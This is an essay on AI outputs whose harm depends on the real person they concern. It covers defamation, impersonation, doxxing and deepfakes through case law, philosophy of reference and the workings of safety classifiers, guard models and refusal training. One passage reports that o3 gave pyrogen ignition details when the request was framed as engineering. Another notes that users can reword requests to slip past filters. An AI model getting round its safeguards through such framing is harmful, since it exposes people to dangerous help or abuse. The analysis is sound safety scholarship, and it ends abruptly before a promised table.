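# AI outputs whose harm depends on whom they are about

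## What it means for harm to depend on whom an output is about

Generative AI systems produce text, images, speech and video, much of it about somebody. The *referent* of an output is the real person, group, organisation or place that it is about. The *content* of an output is what anyone can read, see or hear in it without outside facts about the referent. A *referent-dependent harm* is one that appears or disappears when the referent, or some fact about the referent, changes while the rest of the output stays the same. The main cases are defamation, impersonation, doxxing and synthetic likeness.

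Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph in which a shop assistant takes money from the till and lets a colleague lose her job over it. If the assistant is a character in the user's novel, the paragraph is fiction and nobody has a complaint. If the assistant has the name, street and employer of the woman next door, who never stole anything, and the paragraph passes for fact, it is *defamation*, a false statement of fact that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or organisation. A person or organisation is *identifiable* if an audience can tell, by name or otherwise, that the output refers to them. Deleting the neighbour's name may therefore not help her if people in the town can work out who she is from the street and the shop. Some safety filters define defamation more narrowly. The filter in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification*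 (2026) has a category for defamation of "a real, named person". *VETO* (2026), a project on protecting photographs from AI editing, used realistic generated faces of people who do not exist to study defamatory edits without involving anyone real.

Suppose an actor lets a film studio clone her voice, and the studio uses the clone to generate an emergency broadcast for a disaster film. Someone else uses a clone of a serving minister's voice to read the same script and sends the recording to a radio station. The minister neither recorded nor approved it, so this is *impersonation*, which means presenting words, a voice or an account as those of a real person who did not produce or approve them. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, sort such tactics partly by whether the output depicts a real person or an invented one. They reserve "impersonation" for depictions that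 act on a real person's behalf in real time and call static ones "appropriated likeness", though a recording can falsely attribute words to a minister just as a live call can. Their term for running invented personas online is "sockpuppeting". A fake expert can deceive many readers without taking a real expert's identity.

The address pair needs even less change to the output. A chatbot gives a street address and the hours when someone is usually there. For a florist's shop this is ordinary customer service, but for a woman hiding from a stalker it is *doxxing*, which means exposing a person's identity, address or other private details in a way that opens them to harm. Definitions differ on whether doxxing requires an intent to cause harm. The definition in *Doxing*, a position statement from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, does require it. Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*, requires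 only that a third party release the information intentionally, and notes that journalists have revealed identities without malice. A chatbot that answers a question about an address has no obvious motive, which is a reason to define the harm by what the exposure makes possible.

Douglas also explains why "it was already public" is a weak defence. Douglas describes doxxing as creating a verifiable link between two kinds of knowledge about a person, such as a pseudonym and a legal name, or a legal name and a home address. The separate facts may already be available in scattered or obscure places. Douglas distinguishes doxxing that ends someone's anonymity, doxxing that makes them easy to find, and doxxing that damages their credibility with intimate information. Publishing the stalking victim's address makes her easy to find, even if every neighbour already knows she lives there.

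Finally, suppose an image generator makes two pictures of a woman in a bikini on a beach. The woman in the first is invented, while the woman in the second has the face of an adult student on the user's university course, who knows nothing about it. The second picture is a *synthetic likeness*, which is a generated image, video or voice that is recognisably a real person. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024) uses the term "digital replicas" for a similar class, recordings that "realistically but falsely depict an individual". In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) treat a picture as a likeness if it identifies a person well enough to leave viewers unsure whether it shows that person. A synthetic likeness is not harmful in itself, since people license their faces and voices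 for money, but the classmate gave no such permission.

### Who is meant, what is true, and what they agreed to

The pairs vary who the output is about, what is true of that person, and what that person has agreed to. Identity matters to all four harms because each requires a real person to defame, impersonate, expose or depict. But identity can be hard to establish. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) describe a suspect who has an AI-generated intimate image in a jurisdiction that bans possession of non-consensual intimate imagery. That category covers only real, identifiable adults who did not consent. If the woman in the image is fictional, the image falls outside it, and investigators may have no way of knowing whether she is. According to the paper, existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated image must resemble someone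 before that person counts as identifiable.

Whether an output is true affects defamation and doxxing in opposite ways. If the neighbour did steal the money, the accusation is not defamation. With doxxing, as eSafety notes, the information is usually accurate, which is why a stalker can use it. A wrong address would spare the intended victim but send the stalker to a stranger's door, so the output would still be dangerous, but to someone else. Circumstances matter too. The same address was much less dangerous before the woman was being stalked.

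Consent settles many of the voice and likeness cases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, states that a model should not use a person's name or likeness to sell goods without consent, but can use a licensed likeness within the terms of the permission. Of two identical advertisements, one could break this rule and the other follow it, depending on consent. A lack of consent can also matter when there is no further damage. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that a fake made without permission can wrong the person it shows even if nobody else ever sees it.

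An image does not show whether the person in it consented. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), tools against child sexual abuse material can draw on police databases of known illegal images, because consent is never in question there. A similar database for adults is harder to build, because image data do not automatically record who consented. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of requests for intimate images made to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The researchers could not verify who the requesters were or whether the people in the photographs had agreed, so an annotator had to rely on wording to separate users who wrote as if the photograph showed themselves from users who wrote about someone else. The researchers rightly call this only a proxy, since anyone can write "me" about a photograph of another person.

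### Content that is dangerous whoever it names, and harm that depends on the reader

Working instructions for a bomb are dangerous whether or not they name anyone, because a name doesn't affect what a reader could build. The danger depends on how detailed the instructions are and what the reader intends to do with them.

Sexual imagery of children can be harmful even when it depicts no real child. Mai and colleagues note that some definitions of child sexual abuse material do not require a real child, so a wholly synthetic depiction can qualify. The reasoning that makes a picture of an invented adult acceptable therefore does not apply to a picture of an invented child.

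Harm can also depend on who is reading. This is easy to confuse with dependence on the referent, because in both cases the same content is fine on one occasion and hurtful on another. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed twelve people about ordinary online material that distressed them. One woman had recently miscarried, and a friend's pregnancy announcement devastated her. A man recovering from binge-eating disorder struggled with photographs of meals. The posts distressed these two because of their own circumstances, and nobody had wronged the friend or the diners.

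The remedies therefore differ. A reader is present and can describe what hurts. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built a browser extension that blurs or redraws whatever its user asks to avoid. Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, designed a filter that learns separate thresholds for each user, so one person can screen out violent language and still see rude political argument. The neighbour in the theft paragraph is usually not part of the conversation, and she may never learn why her reputation has suffered. No reader's settings would protect her, because the story damages her reputation even if every reader enjoys it.

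### How classifiers, guard models and refusal training work

AI companies use several kinds of safeguard to keep harmful outputs from users. The simplest is a *content-only classifier*, a program that labels text, images or sound as allowed or not from the content alone. Developers train it on a large collection of examples labelled against a list of forbidden categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a mixture of real-world data with identifying details removed, labels from experts, and synthetic examples. During training, the program learns to give high scores to examples labelled as violations and low scores to the rest. It can then score unlabelled material and classify anything above a set threshold as not allowed.

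*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) is a filter for Bangla-language chatbots, with a classifier trained on 1,664 labelled examples. For each new prompt, the classifier estimates the probability of every possible label. The filter refuses the prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is 0.43 or more. If that probability is lower, the filter checks an uncertainty score, which is one minus the probability of the most likely label, and sends the prompt to review if the score is 0.45 or more. It allows everything else. For example, a prompt goes to review if its probability of "unsafe" is 0.20 and its most likely label has a probability of 0.50, because its uncertainty score is 0.50. The developers also kept a stricter setting that refuses prompts from 0.35, to catch more unsafe ones. A lower threshold usually also leads to more *over-blocking*, the refusal or removal of outputs that harm no one.

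OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that returns scores from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories, among them violence, hate and harassment. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and is flagged. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. No category is specifically for defamation, impersonation, doxxing or synthetic likeness. The tool also does not classify audio, so it could not assess the sound of the minister's cloned voice.

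A classifier of this kind can detect some changes of subject. To reduce bias in its hate category, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Sentences about a demographic group became examples of hate, and sentences about an object such as a "black blanket" became safe examples. The subject alone decides the label here, but the classifier can tell from the words whether the subject is a group or an object. The neighbour's name looks like any other name, so the classifier can't tell from it whether she stole anything.

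A *guard model* is a language model trained to label prompts and responses against a list of harm categories. Each category has a written definition, and some definitions refer to facts outside the text. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, defines defamation as responses "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also covers false claims about organisations. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) audited 17 sets of safety categories to see whether any dealt with children who disclose abuse. They judged that 104 of the 144 categories they could code reliably describe properties of the model's output. They included Llama Guard's defamation category in that group, which is a fair reading of its grammar, but a reader cannot tell from the response alone that it is false.

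Developers often train guard models on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, gives each of its harmful policies, from chemical weapons to defamation, a set of harmless boundary cases. A boundary case for chemical weapons can differ visibly from a violation, such as by leaving out the quantities, but the nearest harmless case to a defamatory sentence may be the same sentence about someone who did what it describes.

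*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes the simplest way for a system to act on a guard model's label. If the label is "safe", the main model answers as normal, and if it is any risk label, the system gives a fixed refusal instead. A gentler approach passes the warning to the main model, which then determines how to respond.

*Refusal training* uses examples to teach the main model itself to decline certain requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that developers mix ordinary prompts and their answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive piece of the paired answer. Refusals need to make up only a small share of the mixture, often around 5%. The model generalises from these examples to similar requests.

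Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the older form of this training at OpenAI as teaching the model to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the prompt. They found it brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details for igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Their replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, grades the answer. Each answer gets one score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for how well it follows the safety policy. The reward is the product of the two, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. The models that assign both scores work from the prompt and the final answer. In the case of the theft at the till, those two texts would be identical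 whether or not the neighbour was a thief.

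## How law and philosophy decide who is meant and who is wronged

A court hearing the neighbour's complaint would ask who read the paragraph about the till, whom those readers thought it was about, and whether she took the money. American judges often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute that has no legal force of its own but carries great weight. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, takes four elements of defamation from it. The statement must be false, defamatory and about the claimant. Someone must have communicated it to a third party without a legal privilege, such as the one that covers testimony in court. Whoever communicated it must have been at least careless. The statement must also either be of a kind that the law treats as damaging in itself, such as an accusation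 of serious crime, or have cost the claimant money.

Defamation requires that a statement reach at least one person other than its subject. The chatbot's theft story meets this requirement if the neighbour's employer asks about her and reads it, but not if she alone does. The statement is defamatory if it tends to lower her standing in the community or discourage people from dealing with her, even if only a substantial and respectable minority would react that way.

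The statement must also be "of and concerning" the claimant. Under the Restatement, this means that a recipient understands, correctly or by a reasonable mistake, that it was intended to refer to her. Not every reader has to recognise her. In Fetler v. Houghton Mifflin (1966), a case about a novel, a federal appeals court thought it enough that people who knew the claimant could tell he was meant.

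### Namesakes, characters, groups and governments

Readers can easily confuse people who share a name. In 1997 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper that had reported the indictment of one lawyer, Eugene Fitzhugh, beside a photograph of another, J. Michael Fitzhugh. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) treats the case as a guide to similar errors by AI systems, and uses the term "libel by juxtaposition" for outputs that join true statements about two people so that they seem to describe one. According to a complaint against Microsoft, its Bing search engine did this to Jeffery Battle, an aerospace lecturer, and Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. The harm came from the word "However", which linked the lecturer's degrees to the other man's prison sentence as if both belonged to one person.

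In Newstead v London Express (1940), a newspaper had reported that Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old man from Camberwell in London, had gone to prison for bigamy. This was true of a barman with that name, but a hairdresser with the same name and about the same age also lived in Camberwell. The English Court of Appeal held that the paper could be liable to the hairdresser, although it had meant the barman and reported accurately about him. Readers might have known which man the paper meant if it had included the word "barman".

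Fiction can defame a real person even if it changes the person's name. Gwen Davis Mitchell attended a nude group therapy session run by Paul Bindrim, a psychologist, and then wrote a novel about a psychiatrist who ran similar sessions and bullied his patients. Unlike Bindrim, the character had long white hair, and his name and profession were also different. In Bindrim v. Mitchell (1979), a California appeals court upheld a judgment for Bindrim because readers familiar with the sessions could take the character for him. Under this ruling, an unflattering detail that a novelist invents to set a character apart from a real person may count as a false statement about that person. A New York court was more protective of writers in Springer v. Viking Press (1982). The character shared the claimant's first name, build and former street but led a very different life, and the court held that the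 similarities did not show that the character was her.

An accusation against a group can harm its members without naming any of them, but whether a member can sue depends largely on the size of the group. In Neiman-Marcus v. Lait (1952), a book about American cities claimed that some of the models at a Dallas department store were prostitutes, and insulted the saleswomen and salesmen in similar terms. All nine models sued, along with 15 of the 25 salesmen and 30 of the 382 saleswomen. The models' claim proceeded without a challenge over group size. The federal court also let the salesmen's claim proceed, but dismissed the saleswomen's because no reasonable reader would take a remark about 382 people as a statement about any one of them. According to the Restatement, there is no fixed limit, but successful claims have usually come from groups of 25 or fewer. A member of a larger group can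 still sue if the circumstances point to that member in particular.

A false statement about an entire religion or ethnic group usually defames nobody in the legal sense, however much it harms the group's members, because defamation law generally requires an identifiable individual. The US Supreme Court upheld a criminal law against group libel in Beauharnais v. Illinois (1952), by five votes to four, but its later free-speech decisions have left that ruling with little force. Many other countries deal with such statements through laws on incitement to hatred, which do not require an identifiable individual.

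Companies can sue over statements that damage their business, and Browning describes a solar firm's claim against Google, whose AI had wrongly named the firm as a defendant in a state lawsuit. Towns and governments generally cannot sue over statements about them. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the city of Chicago's libel suit against a newspaper in 1923, and the House of Lords, then the highest British court, reached the same result in Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers (1993). Both courts feared that public bodies would use libel suits to deter criticism. A mayor can still sue over a statement about the mayor, so if an article says "the council wastes money" and "the mayor steals money", only the second statement can support a claim.

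### Why a public figure has to prove more

Whether a false statement about someone is actionable can depend on that person's standing in public life. The US Supreme Court introduced this rule in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964). The newspaper had run an advertisement by civil rights campaigners that misstated several facts about police conduct in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of the police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury, although the advertisement never named him. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that a public official who sues over official conduct must prove "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the publisher acted out of spite. The Court also found that the advertisement did not sufficiently refer to Sullivan. Otherwise, a city that was barred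 from suing could have had an official sue instead.

The Court extended the rule to public figures outside government in 1967. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), it declined to extend it to private people, because they have less access to the media to answer a falsehood than public figures usually do, and they have not chosen a role that attracts scrutiny, as most public figures have. States may therefore let private people recover by proving negligence, but may not impose liability without fault. Some people are public figures only for a particular controversy. According to the Michigan note, the subject of the statement also matters under the Restatement, so a senator falsely accused over a purely private matter that has no bearing on fitness for office need only show negligence.

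In the example of the theft at the till, the neighbour has to show that whoever published the story failed to take reasonable care over its truth. If the story names the town's mayor instead, a careless publisher who honestly believed it escapes liability. With a chatbot, it is hard to say whose belief counts. Browning proposes asking whether the software's developers and decision-makers knew that what it was communicating was false or likely to be false. Browning also doubts that a state-of-mind test suits statements from a machine, and expects AI libel to strengthen existing calls for the Court to reconsider Sullivan.

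The law of England and Wales has no public-figure rule. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. The defendant must then prove that the statement was substantially true, whereas in the US the claimant must prove it false, at least in matters of public concern. An English newspaper that cannot prove its story can argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. That defence protects careful reporting about anyone, famous or not. The mayor's fame would still matter in England because it could support the public-interest defence, but it would not add to what the mayor must prove.

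### How a name picks out its bearer

Lawyers ask whom an audience took a statement to be about, while philosophers of language have mostly asked what a name refers to, regardless of what anyone understood. On the description theory, a name refers to whoever fits a description that speakers associate with it. "Aristotle" might refer to whoever taught Alexander the Great, or to whoever fits enough of a cluster of such descriptions.

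Saul Kripke attacked this theory in lectures that became *Naming and Necessity* (1980). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* explains, Kripke proposed that a name starts with a "baptism", in which someone attaches it to a person or thing. Others learn the name from those who were there and pass it on, forming a chain. A later speaker refers to the person at the start of the chain, even if everything the speaker believes about that person is false.

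Defamation needs something like Kripke's account of names to be true. Suppose a reader has heard of the neighbour only through the false story that she took money from the till. If her name meant "the shop assistant who took the money", then for that reader it would refer to whoever took the money, or to no one, and the story could hardly be false about her. On Kripke's account, the name refers to her whatever the reader believes, so the story is about her and is false.

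The account also makes sense of namesakes. Kripke held that, in a technical sense, people called "Alice" have different names with the same spelling, one for each baptism. Which name a speaker is using depends on the chain behind it. But a name's referent can change even when the chain is unbroken, as the philosopher Gareth Evans showed with the example of "Madagascar". The name once referred to part of the African mainland, and came to mean the island through a misunderstanding that Marco Polo passed on.

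### Whether a language model's words refer to anyone

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this picture to AI. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. A student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke is wrong, since Gödel proved it, and he knows nothing else about Peano. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this is because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

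Mandelkern and Linzen dispute the common argument that a language model is in the ants' position because it has only ever processed strings of symbols. They reply that the strings in its training data have histories that tie them to people and things, and that the model, like Luke, does not need access to those histories. They think the question is whether the model counts as a member of the community that uses the name, and they leave it open.

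Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history alone cannot settle what it refers to. "Water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, but every encounter with water in the word's history was also an encounter with oxygen, so something else must explain why the word refers to one and not the other. For names, Ostertag points to Kripke's condition that whoever learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Those who think language models can refer must then show that a model can have this intention, or that Kripke was wrong to require it. Ostertag leaves both possibilities open.

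Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, conclude that models' outputs have no literal meaning because models lack suitable intentions. They begin with ambiguous words. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, the speaker's intention settles whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment, but nothing settles this when a model produces the same sentence. They extend the argument to all words, because the link between any sound or mark and its meaning is a convention, and an intention is needed to determine which convention applies. The argument from ambiguity is stronger than the extension. It fits the two Battles well, since a model that merges two men cannot be said to have meant one of them.

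Other accounts do not require an intention behind the words for them to have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare a model with a photocopier. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the machine ran by accident, because the original page referred to him. They argue that new sentences can also inherit meaning if the process that produces them reliably preserves the intelligibility of its source material. On this view, "Barack Obama was born in 1564" would be false but meaningful, even if no human had ever written it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also set a low bar for meaning and base it on the social conventions of language. They discuss a writer to whom ChatGPT attributed lines she had never written. They point out that anyone who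 complains that ChatGPT fabricated the quotations accepts that its words could have referred to her essay correctly.

### An accusation that fits a real person by accident

These theories agree more often than the disputes between them suggest. Suppose the neighbour's employer asks a chatbot about her by name and it invents the theft. The chatbot takes her name from the question, and the name traces back to the people who gave it to her. For Lederman and Mahowald, the answer can therefore be a false statement about her. Mandelkern and Linzen would agree if the model belongs to the speech community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the answer is a statement about anyone, but they accept that people can acquire true beliefs from such text. Her employer can acquire a false belief in the same way and dismiss her.

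The theories give different answers when a statement seems to be about a real person whom nobody had in mind. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* printed a humorous sketch about a churchwarden, "Artemus Jones", who was enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The paper said it had invented the churchwarden. A barrister called Artemus Jones, who was not a churchwarden, sued, and witnesses testified that they had taken the sketch to be about him. He won £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award in the English case Hulton v Jones (1910), ruling that the paper's lack of intention was no defence.

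If a chatbot had written the sketch, then on Kripke's account it would not be about the barrister, provided the name began with the sketch. Kripke held that even discovering a real detective with all of Sherlock Holmes's exploits would not show that Conan Doyle had written about him. A description theorist would ask how much of the description fits. The barrister had the unusual name but not the church office, while a story that also gave his profession and address might pick him out by accident. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, follow Kripke in holding that factors outside the speaker's mind determine what a name is about. Lederman and Mahowald describe another part of Cappelen and Dever's work, in which text can have meaning because of how its readers would understand it. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that such a theory can explain why a sentence formed by wind in the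 sand is meaningless. That is a fair objection to a theory of meaning, but it matters less to a court, which deals with text that someone has published.

It is also harder to find out whether a model invented a name than whether the *Sunday Chronicle* did. An editor can testify about where a character came from, but a model's training data may contain the real person's name many times, and an output that looks like a coincidence may have drawn on those pages. An output may also refer to a real person without using their real name. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure under a made-up name, it produced "Marion Starlight", whose career in the French Revolution matched Robespierre's. They judge that the new name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although it presumably never had before.

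An accidental match can also become deliberate. If a reader mistakes the invented churchwarden for the barrister and repeats the story as gossip about him, the name refers to the barrister when the reader uses it, much as "Madagascar" came to refer to the island. The damage to the barrister's reputation is the same as if the author had meant him.

Legal systems differ over who should bear the loss from the accident. Since Gertz, an American claimant in the barrister's position would have to show that the publisher was at fault, and a publisher who could not reasonably have known of him might not be. English law has also limited Hulton v Jones in one respect. In O'Shea v MGN (2001), a woman complained that an advertisement for a pornographic website showed a model who looked just like her. The judge accepted that people might reasonably think it was her, but held that requiring publishers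 to check every photograph for unknown lookalikes would restrict free expression too much. Image generators raise the same difficulty, since a face they invent may resemble a stranger whom neither the user nor the company has heard of.

### What is wrong with exposing an address or borrowing a voice

Truth is a complete defence to defamation, so the woman hiding from a stalker needs another kind of complaint. Helen Nissenbaum offers one in her theory of *contextual integrity*, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work. She argues that each social setting has norms about how information should flow, and she rejects a simple division of facts into public and private. She describes a flow by whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. A change in any of these can violate the norms.

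The woman's postman uses her address to deliver letters, and her doctor keeps it on file in confidence. When a chatbot gives the address to a man who asks when she is usually at home, the subject and the information are the same, but the recipient and the terms are different. The florist put its address on its website for strangers to find, so giving the man the shop's address is consistent with the terms on which the florist released it.

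One objection to contextual integrity is that established norms may themselves be bad. Villagers may expect one another to keep quiet about a violent husband, and a journalist who names him breaks that norm. Nissenbaum answers that a breach is only a reason for suspicion. We then have to compare how the old and new flows of information affect the people involved and how well each serves the purposes of the setting. This comparison justifies the journalist, but it requires a moral judgment that the norms were supposed to make easier. Chatbots add another difficulty, because people use the same window as a directory, a search engine and a confidant, and the norms for these differ.

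Impersonation wrongs two sets of people. Listeners to the minister's cloned voice form false beliefs and may act on them. The minister is wronged even if the script is harmless, because someone else has used the authority of the office and made the minister seem to say things they never chose to say. Regina Rini and Leah Cohen, in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), describe a further burden they call "illocutionary wronging", in which the victim of a convincing fake has to speak to deny it and may have to discuss publicly a matter they would rather not mention.

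### Whether a labelled fake still wrongs its subject

Suppose that the picture of the classmate in a bikini carries a caption saying that AI made it, and everyone who sees it believes the caption. An account based on deception then gives little reason to object to the picture. She also suffers little illocutionary wronging, because she has nothing to deny. Rini and Cohen also make an objection that applies with or without a caption. They object to pornographic fakes that join one woman's face to another's body because these treat both women as material for a compliant figure that can never refuse.

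Adrienne de Ruiter argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) that deepfakes are not wrong in themselves, and judges them by whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether the fake deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. For de Ruiter, the distinctive wrong is using someone's face or voice to portray them in a way they would not accept, because our faces and voices are so closely tied to who we are that we have a claim over how others use digital copies of them. If so, the caption reduces the deception but does not remove the central wrong. Kirkpatrick's argument about fakes that nobody else sees, discussed earlier, supports a similar conclusion.

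The main difficulty for both is explaining how a private fake differs from a private thought. Most people do not think that a sexual fantasy about an acquaintance wrongs her, even if she would object to it. Carl Öhman posed this problem in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020). He concluded that the difference appears only when one considers the part such fakes play in the degradation of women, not when one compares a single fake with a single fantasy. Another reply is that a file, unlike a thought, can leak. That is a good reason not to make the file, but it shows only that the woman is put at risk, whereas de Ruiter and Kirkpatrick claim that making the file already wrongs her.

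The Michigan note opens with events that support the view that deception is not essential. Boys at a New Jersey high school shared AI-generated nude images of girls in their year. The girls had not seen the images and knew they were fake, because one of the boys had told them what had happened, but they still described it as a violation. Their distress does not prove that a labelled fake always wrongs its subject, and they had reason to fear that other people would believe the images. But an account that considers only deceived viewers would leave out most of what the girls complained of.

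### Whether a pornographic deepfake defames

The Michigan note makes a strong case that a realistic sexual deepfake is often defamatory. A picture can count as a statement of fact, and courts have long treated doctored photographs as libels. The video falsely conveys that the woman performed the acts in it and took part in making pornography. Her acquaintances recognise her face, so the video concerns her even if it doesn't name her. Its maker knows it is fake, which satisfies even the actual malice test that public figures must meet, so a famous singer could prove fault as well as a private student could.

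A label disclosing that an image or video is fake usually defeats a defamation claim. In Byrd v. Hustler Magazine (1983), a Florida court agreed that a doctored photograph of a man making an obscene gesture would, on its own, have suggested that he had posed for it. The court found no false statement of fact, however, because the caption disclosed the alteration. But if a friend of the maker reposts a video without its label, the friend may be liable for defamation even though the original was not defamatory.

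Some scholars raise a deeper objection, that courts lend support to a prejudice whenever they compensate someone for its effects. To call the video defamatory is to say that a woman falls in the esteem of her community if people think she posed nude or made pornography, and perhaps she should not. Courts have accepted this objection in other kinds of cases. In 1888 the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld a judgment that a defendant had defamed a white man by identifying him as Black, and said that it dealt with social prejudices simply as facts, but later courts refused to treat such statements as defamatory. In 2017 a Los Angeles court reasoned similarly when the fitness instructor Richard Simmons sued over a false report of gender transition. The judge acknowledged widespread hostility to transgender people but would not "validate those prejudices by legally recognizing them".

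The note replies that a court can recognise a prejudice without approving of it, and that several courts have said so in their judgments. It adds that if a court refuses to recognise the prejudice, the victim bears the harm. A man who makes a sexual video to shame a classmate could rely on her community's prejudice to hurt her, then tell the judge that the community ought not to be prejudiced. Meanwhile, the classmate may have lost a job offer. That financial loss does not depend on whether the employer believed the video, since an employer who knows it is fake may still decide that hiring her is not worth the trouble.

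This reply is convincing about harm. Defamation remains a poor fit because the claimant has to argue that the conduct in the video would disgrace her, and because a caption may defeat her claim without ending her distress. De Ruiter's account avoids both problems. Under it, the student can object to a sexual image of herself that she never agreed to without conceding that images of women who did agree are shameful.

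### The case for satire, criticism and reporting

An objection from the person depicted is not always enough to condemn an output, since few politicians enjoy being mocked. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a parody advertisement in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell appeared to recall a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The Court saw no principled way to separate outrageous political cartoons from the rest. Political cartoonists exploit the features and embarrassments of real people, so drawing an invented senator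 would be safer but would usually defeat the purpose.

The law gives criticism similar protection. According to the Restatement, an opinion is defamatory only if it implies undisclosed defamatory facts. "The mayor is a disgrace" is an opinion, while "if you knew what I know about the mayor's accounts, you would call the mayor a disgrace" implies facts that may be false. Reporters need protection for honest mistakes as well as the defence of truth. In Sullivan, the Court reasoned that critics who had to guarantee every detail would hold back even true statements, because they might not be able to prove them or afford the trial.

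The argument also applies to some disclosures of private facts. In Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989), a newspaper published a rape victim's full name, copied from a police report that the sheriff's department had left in its press room. The Court set aside her damages award because the paper had lawfully obtained truthful information about a matter of public significance, but it did not rule that truthful publication can never be punished. The victim had testified that a man phoned her mother and threatened to rape her daughter again, and that she had to move. The article was accurate and the crime was a proper subject for a newspaper, but readers could have learned about it without her name.

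## Why a filter that sees only content must make errors

A court can hear witnesses on whom a statement refers to and whether it is true, but a content-only classifier has only the statement. This limits the classifier's accuracy, and the limit can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The lowest possible error rate

Let h(c) be the share of outputs with the same content, c, that are harmful once the referent, the truth and the consent are known. A filter that sees only content has to treat all these outputs alike. If it allows them, it is wrong about the harmful share, h(c), and if it blocks them, it is wrong about the harmless share, 1 − h(c). Its error rate on this content is therefore at least min(h(c), 1 − h(c)), and its overall error rate is at least the average of that minimum across all the outputs it receives.

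Choosing at random does not help. A filter that blocks a random fraction q of the identical cases is wrong in a fraction (1 − q)h(c) + q(1 − h(c)) of them. This is a weighted average of the error rates from allowing every case, h(c), and blocking every case, 1 − h(c), so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two.

Suppose a filter receives 800 harmless recipes, 100 harmful sets of working bomb instructions, and 100 accusations of theft that differ only in the name, which the filter ignores. Of the accusations, 40 are false and harmful. The best possible rule blocks the bomb instructions and allows everything else, making 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, or 4%. More data or computing power would not reduce this, because even a perfect estimate of h(c) gives only the share of accusations that are false and does not identify which ones are false.

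Statisticians call this limit the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes it as "the minimal inevitable error of any classifier" and defines it as the average of one minus the probability of the most likely label. With only two labels, harmful and harmless, this equals the average of min(h(c), 1 − h(c)).

Human reviewers face the same limit. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) says that even with a solid policy, it is hard to make correct decisions without "context that you might not actually have access to".

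The value of h(c) also depends on who uses the service. The paragraph about the till may nearly always be fiction on a site for novelists, but nearly always a real accusation on a site for reviewing employees. h(c) can also change when users react to the filter. If an image editor refuses requests that mention an ex-girlfriend, people who want such pictures can leave out the word, which raises the harmful share of neutrally worded requests.

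### What the errors cost

The bound counts all errors equally, but a missed abuse is usually worse than a wrong refusal. Suppose an image editor receives 1,000 identical requests to edit a photograph of an adult. In 100 of them, the person shown has not consented, and nothing in the requests reveals which ones. A missed abuse counts as 20 units of harm and a wrong refusal as 1. The check in the last row catches 90% of the abuses and wrongly stops 5% of the other requests. All of these numbers are invented.

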